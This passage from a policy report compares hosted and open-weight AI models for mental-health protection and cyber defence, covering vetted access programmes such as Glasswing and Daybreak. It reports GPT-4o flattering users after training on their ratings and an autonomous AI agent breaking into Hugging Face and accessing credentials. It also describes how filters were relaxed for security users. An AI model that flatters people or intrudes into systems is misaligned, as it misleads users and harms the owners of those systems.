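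New York State passed a law in May 2025, in force since that November, that requires companion services to detect signs of suicidal thinking, direct the user to help, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. California passed a similar law in October 2025, with additional protections for minors and a right for injured users to sue. Exposure to these services alone had prompted almost no legislative response, and lawmakers acted only after a bereaved parent identified the danger.

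Both laws place their duties on whoever operates the service, regardless of which model it uses, so they should outlast several generations of models. But when a teenager runs a companion model on his own computer, there is no operator to detect anything.

### Mental health

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described reckless plans or delusions. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

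According to OpenAI's own account of the episode, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. It also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Afterwards it promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a launch.

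Public use therefore exposed a fault that private testing had missed, and hosting let OpenAI remove it for everyone within days. This episode is among the most direct evidence in favor of hosted products. But it also shows that public feedback can mislead a company, since users' approval helped cause the fault.

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many people in any population that large are in distress. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count, but only a host could have produced even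 a rough estimate.

An earlier warning came in 2023, when Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a man who had confided for weeks in a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot ran on a modified open-weight model. Another came in March 2025, when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people in which the heaviest ChatGPT users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial could not establish that heavy use was the cause.

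OpenAI made larger changes after another death, that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the same day the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It added parental controls in September. In October it reported that, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, it had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, measured by its own standards. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages so that it could apply stricter settings to minors. OpenAI had been working on some of this before the lawsuit, but the order of events suggests that public harm determined when the changes came.

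Even a company that hosts its own model can find it awkward to withdraw it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Parental controls and age checks apply to the account, so they carry over to each new model on the service but not to a model that somebody has downloaded.

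### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Anthropic ran a survey to test how using AI affects people's expectations.

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). One set asked when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, as Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary.

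The public and the staff had very different expectations for the next few years. 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by then, while the staff expected 75%. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job, compared with 5% of American workers.

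In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups do not differ in how they think the labour market works, and point instead to their different experience of what AI can do.

One reading is that people learn from a product what it can do today, but very little about how fast it is improving. Somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes sees slightly better answers each year, whereas an engineer who hands over a week's work notices when AI first completes it. The survey offers some support for this. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily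 use and terrifying in its trajectory". If this reading is correct, launching a better chatbot every few months will prepare people only for capabilities that already exist.

But the staff may be wrong. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and many of them will profit if it does. Their jobs also involve a lot of programming, which AI does unusually well. A smaller problem is that the two groups had different answer options. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out, while employees could only skip a question. Similar gaps exist outside Anthropic, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found wide differences between AI experts and the public over jobs, the economy and healthcare.

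The survey cannot separate the effect of experience from self-selection. A better test would be to give ordinary workers the tools that Anthropic's staff use and survey them again after six months. Even without such an experiment, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44% when the pollsters repeated the questions to 7,613 adults in September. People had only a month between polls to learn from using a product, so news coverage may have had a larger effect, though sampling variation could explain some of the change.

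Institutions prepare for the AI they expect, so they may prepare for the wrong thing. A head teacher who expects AI in 2030 to be a better version of today's chatbot will write a policy on essays. If developers are right about what is coming, telling her what they expect might prepare her better than another release would.

### Organisations as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer an explanation for the delays. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a capability changes society only when people reorganise their work, rules and institutions around it, and they do this more slowly than capabilities improve.

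Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to pass clinical trials that take years. People who believe that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases overlook these trials, while defenders of the existing system do no more than point to them. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how drug testing could become faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation, and what regulators would have to change.

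Kapoor and colleagues make the same complaint about AI policy. Many heads of AI companies expect sufficiently capable AI to overcome institutional obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

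Schools and courts fit this account well. Teachers still lacked training and clear rules long after students had access to chatbots. Lawyers who cited chatbot-invented cases in court filings were already required to check their citations and had the databases to do so. A longer gap between GPT-4 and its successors would have helped schools only if someone had used the time to train teachers.

The evidence from Anthropic itself is mixed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Human attention had become the limit, since even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. That supports Kapoor and colleagues. Yet staff also began building tools to monitor the agents, and the company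 produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. An organisation with the determination, money and technical staff to change can evidently do so quickly, but a school district has less of all three.

A more serious difficulty is that individuals can use AI without anyone's permission. Students used ChatGPT before their schools had a policy on it, and fraudsters don't need an organisation to approve their tools. Slow organisations therefore delay the benefits of AI and the defences against it more than they delay misuse by individuals. A firm's slowness softens the disruption from automating its accounts, but it also leaves the firm exposed for longer when it needs a new rule against forged invoices.

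AI might also loosen the bottleneck by doing the reorganisation itself, or it might speed up AI research so much that institutions lose whatever time they had to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues are testing the second possibility. In their first evaluations of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

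Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond controlling who has them. In their view, publishing weights helps society adapt where it removes an obstacle for an organisation. Access to a downloadable model is no substitute for training teachers or having lawyers check citations, but it might help an organisation whose confidentiality rules exclude hosted models.

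## What can defenders do with weights that they cannot do through an API?

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. To work out what the agent had done, the company's staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first submitted the log to leading hosted models, which blocked the requests. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours, when it usually takes days.

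The log was full of real attack commands, and a safety filter cannot determine from such text whether the sender is investigating or planning a break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much but not all of the work. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It objected that the filters had stopped the victim while no usage policy bound the attacker.

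Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing the models internally and had made them less likely to refuse. Nobody outside the company could have used these versions through ChatGPT or downloaded them. The incident is therefore evidence only about what one victim could use in its defence, not about whether hosted or open-weight models are more dangerous when attackers use them.

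GLM-5.2's contribution was speed, since Hugging Face's staff would presumably have worked through the log more slowly without it. The company's monitoring system had already detected the intrusion, and staff closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials by ordinary means. A few days can matter a great deal in a break-in, because an intruder can keep using a stolen password until somebody changes it. But the estimate of time saved is Hugging Face's own, and the company benefits when open models look useful. OpenAI does confirm that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the events when the two security teams made contact.

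Few victims could have done the same. GLM-5.2 is a very large model that needs expensive hardware, and it was only about a month old, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose a capable model, check it and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. In a comment under the disclosure, one reader asked whether that was realistic for a small company without a powerful server, and another replied that four desktop machines would be enough. Even if that is right, the company needs someone who knows how to set them up.

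### Refusals and confidentiality

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, so no provider could refuse the work and the evidence stayed inside the company. A firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company may also avoid refusals, but it still sends its logs to that company.

Providers can lift refusals for customers they trust, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident by adding it to a programme for vetted security users. Developers can also train open-weight models to refuse, so having the weights doesn't guarantee that a model will help. GLM-5.2, however, refuses very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test.

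If defenders have a model's weights, no outside company can block their requests during an emergency, and they can remove any refusals the developer trained into the model. Attackers with the weights have the same advantages. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Hugging Face overstates the defensive value of open models.

Confidentiality is harder for a hosted provider to match. The log contained references to stolen credentials, and none of this material left Hugging Face while GLM-5.2 was analysing it. The company had at first been willing to send the log to outside providers, so confidentiality was an added benefit rather than its reason for switching. For other defenders, it is the deciding factor. In *Antares*, a paper from the network equipment company Cisco, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) point out that corporate security policies often forbid staff to send source code to an outside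 API. A contract can limit what a provider does with the code, but the code still leaves the company's systems. Defenders also cannot use an outside API on a network deliberately cut off from the internet.

### Training a model for defence

Weights also let defenders change a model, which Hugging Face does not report having done. Cisco's Antares models, first released in July 2026, are a well-documented example of models changed this way. Their narrow task is to search a program's source code for files that contain a given type of flaw, such as a failure to check what users type in, so that a person can repair those files.

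Cisco started with three small versions of Granite 4.0, an open-weight model from IBM, as its base models. They have between 350 million and 3 billion parameters. Cisco wanted models that could run on a laptop or a single graphics chip, because a search involves reading one file after another, and every step takes time and money on a large model.

Cisco then assembled labelled cases, which are examples with the right answer attached. Each case paired a complete program that had a known flaw with the names of the files where the flaw was, and the cases covered 255 types of weakness. A bank that wanted to catch fraud would instead pair customers' emails with its investigators' verdicts. Cisco also collected worked examples of security reasoning and code searches, and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write many of them.

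In the first stage of training, the models learned to imitate the worked examples. In the second, they attempted each search several times. A program scored each attempt against the labels, with a penalty for invented file names, and training adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Each stage ran on a single server with eight high-end graphics chips, which many companies and universities can afford to rent.

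Vijay and colleagues then tested the models on 500 tasks from 290 real programs and checked that none overlapped with the labelled training cases. Each model received a general description of a type of flaw, could use 15 commands to inspect the program, and then named the files it suspected. The F1 score combines the share of named files that were flawed with the share of flawed files that the model named, and a perfect score is 1.

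| Model | Availability | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Hosted | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | Announced, but not in the first release | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | Hosted | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | Open weights | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) | Open weights | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted | 0.152 |
| Antares-350M | Open weights | 0.135 |
| Granite 4.0 350M, before fine-tuning | Open weights | 0.001 |

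Finally, a company can run the finished model on its own machines, where it returns a ranked list of files for a person to check. Cisco's software can also connect to a model hosted elsewhere, so the code stays private only if the company runs the model itself.

Antares-3B did about as well as GPT-5.5 and better than GLM-5.2, which is some 250 times larger. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* (2026), one run of the whole test cost about $141 with GPT-5.5, $12.50 with GLM-5.2 and less than a dollar with Antares. At that price, a university or a small public agency could check its code after every change. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) also describes the main attraction as cheap, repeated searches that don't require sending code to an outside provider.

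But all the scores are low. On an average task, Antares-3B found about 22% of the flawed files, and only about 30% of the files it named were flawed. Cisco designed the benchmark itself, and every task in this test contained a flaw. The benchmark has a second part, made of repaired programs, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it, so they give no rate of false alarms on sound code. That rate matters because a team that scans its code every day will soon ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

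The Granite model's near-zero score also makes the gain from fine-tuning look larger than it is. The unmodified models could not work properly in the search loop, so fine-tuning partly taught them to use the tools. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so GPT-5.5 was no longer its newest model when the paper appeared in August.

The download page for the smallest model, Cisco's *antares-350m*, lists further limits. The model does best on flaws that leave a distinctive pattern in the code's text. It does poorly on flaws that require understanding how the program behaves, and on large programs, where 15 commands are not enough. The page recorded 839 downloads in a month, which is few for a tool meant for every security team. Cisco reviews each request for access by hand, although the licence lets anyone who obtains the model pass it on.

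Cisco could have done only part of this through an API that allows fine-tuning. It trained the models to form similar internal representations of similar material, such as lists of files from two different programs, which requires access to a model's internals. The resulting models were also small enough to run on a customer's laptop.

### How far fine-tuning goes

An earlier Cisco project shows more clearly what fine-tuning improves. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by further training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a large collection of security texts. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) found that the first version matched GPT-4o-mini, a small hosted model, on some security tasks. Cisco later trained a version that reasons at length before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026)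 compares it with 18 other models.

In one test, the models had to match descriptions of known software flaws to standard categories of weakness. Cisco's model got 75.3% right, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary chat version of Llama and 72.8% for GPT-5. On more recent flaws, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, Cisco's model scored 70.4%, far above Llama's 47.3% but about the same as GPT-5's 70.1%.

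GPT-5 beat Cisco's model on the other eight security tests, some by a wide margin. On questions that required several steps of reasoning about threats, GPT-5 scored 64.3% and Cisco's model scored 41.1%. Cisco's model also did slightly worse than ordinary Llama on two tests of general security knowledge. So fine-tuning can make a small model as good as a leading hosted one at a particular job where a defender has plenty of examples, but it does not make the model good at security analysis in general, which is closer to what Hugging Face needed in July.

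Yang and colleagues also used a hosted model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to help generate more than two million training examples for the open model. This makes it harder to credit the gains to open weights alone, although the teacher model does not have to be hosted, as Antares shows.

Defenders can also fine-tune models to screen content. OpenAI turned its gpt-oss models into gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges whether text breaks a policy written by the user. A school or an online forum could use it to screen messages without sending them to OpenAI. The French company Mistral offers a similar model, Shieldstral, which also screens images. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size.

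*CourtGuard* (2026) compared the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model with gpt-oss-20b, the model OpenAI fine-tuned to make it, as judges of unsafe content. The fine-tuned model scored higher in every category where either scored above zero. The smallest gap was 0.91 against 0.83, and the largest was 0.89 against 0.36. But CourtGuard's own method, which adds steps around an unmodified gpt-oss-20b, scored higher still in most categories. Someone could build the same steps around a hosted model, so even a large gain from fine-tuning does not prove that the defender needed weights.

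Hosted models also make mistakes at this job. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, examined a sample of GPT-5.5's failures on one type of rule. In 54% of them, the model had reacted to surface cues without checking whether the rule applied.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuning a model, even on harmless data, can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. The framework, co-written by GLM-5.2's developer Z.ai, also lists incident response among the benefits of open weights. Cisco did not train Antares to refuse requests, and it tells users to isolate the model from the network, restrict who can use it and have a person check its output. A hosted provider would handle some of these precautions, but a defender who downloads the model has to handle them all.

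### What the AI Cyber Challenge finalists used

If defenders needed open weights, the best teams would probably have chosen them. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where each system worked on its own for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on real open-source software. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

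The finalists relied almost entirely on hosted models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied all seven systems and found that about 94% of the spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google's Gemini and xAI. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used them in the final. One team's fine-tuned Llama model helped pick out the code that its repair system needed.

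These teams used hosted models, and every system found at least one previously unknown flaw. Together they found 25 such flaws and repaired 12. Six of the seven also found at least seven planted flaws that a standard automated method had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage over that method to language models. Part of the work was to produce inputs that proved a flaw was real, which is close to what an attacker does. Hosted models can evidently do sensitive defensive work when their filters do not block it.

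A tool's code can also be open when the weights of the model it uses are not. The competition's rules required finalists to publish their systems' code, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report. Any defender can now study and adapt that code, but to run it they must pay for a hosted model or connect an open one.

Zhang and colleagues say that the teams avoided fine-tuning because it was costly, its results were uncertain and training data was hard to obtain. Writing better instructions for a leading hosted model was less risky. The competition also favored hosted models by providing the language-model budget as credits for them. A team that ran its own model would probably have paid for it out of its computing budget. The 94% figure therefore reflects which hosted models the teams bought and may miss some use of open ones.

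Teams in the competition also lacked the best reason to run a model in-house, which is to protect secrets, because all the software was based on public code. A hospital investigating a break-in would have that reason, since its logs are full of patients' records. It is also unlikely to be able to spend hundreds of dollars on each project, as the finalists could, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that small teams can easily adopt systems like the finalists'. Open models have also improved. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 ten months after the final, so teams choosing today would have a stronger open alternative.

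### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Soon after Hugging Face's disclosure, the chip company NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for AI security. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* names more than 100 founding partners, including Cisco, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The announcement presents the Hugging Face incident as proof that defenders need advanced open models and urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on them.

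Many of the alliance's partners would profit if governments and customers accepted its argument. NVIDIA sells chips for running open models, and Hugging Face distributes the models. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models and that defenders also need closed ones. But the alliance's account of its main example goes beyond the evidence. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that Hugging Face could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because it had open models. Hugging Face claimed only that GLM-5.2 had reduced days of analysis to hours.

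The alliance's clearest offering at its launch was NOOA, a research framework that NVIDIA published on the code-sharing site GitHub. It helps developers test and trace what an AI agent does, so a company could use it to investigate why its agent deleted a file. The announcement also lists members' other projects, including a safer file format for weights from Hugging Face, HPE's contributions to a standard for verifying the identity of AI agents, and a Microsoft system in which several agents search for flaws and debate what they find. SpaceXAI published its coding agent and said it planned to release the weights of its Grok models.

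Some of these tools could make defenders safer, but most are software that surrounds a model, and much of it could work with a hosted model too. Neither founding statement measures whether defenders with open weights stop more attacks, or stop them sooner, than defenders with good hosted access. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future competition with a separate track for systems built on open models, which could help answer this. The alliance's members have enough chips and money to support such a competition.

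## Can vetted access to hosted models serve defenders instead?

Hugging Face downloaded a model that would read attack commands. A provider could have met the same need by verifying Hugging Face's identity and relaxing its filters for the company. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the general case for such substitutes in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They examined three expected benefits of publishing a model: outsiders can test it, useful research speeds up, and control does not stay with a few companies. For each, they looked for a less risky way to get much of the same benefit, such as giving auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have. They admitted that these alternatives also have shortcomings.

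Seger and colleagues base their case on a difference between AI models and ordinary software. When a program's code is public, outsiders can find its bugs and help fix them, which tends to favour defenders. Flaws in a model are harder to find and correct, and a criminal who has the weights has no reason to install the correction. Seger and colleagues therefore expected that publishing weights would increasingly favour attackers as models improved. They also thought some models would become safe to publish later, once society could cope better, so restricting access may give society time to prepare.

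In 2024, OpenAI proposed warning operators of critical infrastructure about a powerful model and letting them use it early to strengthen their defences. It compared this to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program normally gives its maker about 90 days to repair it before publishing the flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can offer a similar head start before publishing the weights, and Z.ai has tried this with a two-week delay.

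The analogy is imperfect because a single flaw usually has one owner, and the secrecy can end once the owner has fixed it. A model that is good at finding flaws exposes thousands of them, in software that many different people maintain, and a rival may release a similar model before they have fixed them all. The value of the head start depends on how much they repair before then.

### Project Glasswing

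Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines remotely. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model for defensive work. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

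Anthropic chose the members itself, largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Members could then use the model for work that Anthropic's public models mostly block, such as penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weak points).

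By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He offered no comparison, and AISI had reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. He had better grounds for complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic had at first bound its partners to confidentiality too, but dropped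 that restriction in May.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best public figures on repairs come from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws that have reached its disclosure process, and Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has followed that ledger since the spring. The table combines September figures from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) with November figures from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

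| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entered in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 2,073 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 0.6% of the possible flaws. That figure is a little unfair because it includes flaws they hadn't been told about, but they had fixed only about 4% of the reported ones. The trend is more worrying, because more than 2,000 reports were already waiting in early September and the ledger gained just 15 fixes in the next two months.

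Anthropic had foreseen the problem in May, when it said that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become harder than finding them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, though that presumably leaves out flaws that nobody patched. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Garrity concluded that the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms was shifting onto the maintainers Glasswing had promised to help.

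However, the 217 fixes are only part of Glasswing's output. The ledger leaves out flaws that members find in their own code, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 in a single Firefox release. Anthropic also warned that the ledger may miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, the blogger claudenews (2026) relays that the partners had verified 129,000 findings by October, and rightly adds that verifying a flaw does not fix it.

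Companies seem to fix flaws much faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells more widely, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed this speed largely to the customers repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This is a good reason to give the model to whoever can change the code. It also suggests that publishing the weights of Mythos would have done little to reduce the backlog, because volunteers already had more reports than they had time to handle.

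The head start may not last much longer. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument, describing the present as a limited "defender's window". Both companies are trying to use this time, the adaptation buffer, to make repairs.

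### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its own programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic had picked a few dozen important organisations, but OpenAI wanted to admit anyone who could show they did legitimate security work. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

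OpenAI's approach does differ from Anthropic's, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also noted, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. In April, Anthropic opened a broader Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on its less powerful models for security professionals.

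OpenAI's hosted models can refuse a request because a separate filter blocks it or because OpenAI trained the model to decline it. Ordinary approval mainly relaxes the filter, while OpenAI trains its "Cyber" models to decline fewer requests. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a repair works. GPT-5.5 refuses by default but writes the code for a verified user. If that user then asks to run the code against a live server, GPT-5.5 still refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it. The filters should still block requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

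The checks on individuals are fairly strict. OpenAI now says an applicant must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity, and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations explain what they want to do and which workspace they will use, and OpenAI reviews each request. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

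OpenAI's announcements include no total for flaws found and fixed through Trusted Access. The nearest figure is for Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, which by April had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws. OpenAI has also used a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, and in August it was still working with others to repair them. These figures are weak evidence of what the programme's outside members have achieved.

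### Changes after the Hugging Face break-in

Both programmes existed in July 2026, when hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said afterwards that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the filters, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). Her claim was slightly too strong, since Trusted Access already covered malware analysis, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the attack, too late to help.

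On 10 August OpenAI reorganised Trusted Access, now part of a larger effort called Daybreak, into two tiers. The listed uses of the lower tier include incident response. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the verification programme and created three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Members of every tier can use Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
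|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, simulated attacks |
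| Anthropic Specialized Access | Existing Glasswing members move here | Work that needs the fewest blocks, under the strictest checks |

It is unclear how much the lower tiers help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Most of these requests resemble attacks, so the low score with Blue access doesn't mean the model would refuse to read a victim's logs. But OpenAI published no comparable figure for analysing logs, the task that failed in July.

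Both companies also began to do more for defenders with little money. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. It also promised Blue access at half price to every verified government entity in the United States. Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

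In October Anthropic added a free scanner that open-source maintainers can request, and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. When announcing these, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who gets in, and how quickly

A defender with vetted access can use a stronger model than any they could download, without buying a server to run it. The provider can also watch for abuse and close the accounts of users who abuse the model. OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI pointed out that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware.

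Small organisations benefit from vetted access even when they don't have it themselves. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a village school receives the update, so it made sense to start with the makers of widely used software. But Microsoft can't examine the school's logs after a break-in or notice that a caretaker's old account still works. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced tools. OpenAI has approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, a small fraction of that number. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying for a subsidy doesn't guarantee eligibility or any particular timeline. A consultant who looks after the computers of ten dental practices can't share approved access with them, because OpenAI forbids members to extend it to customers and directs such services to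 a separate partner programme.

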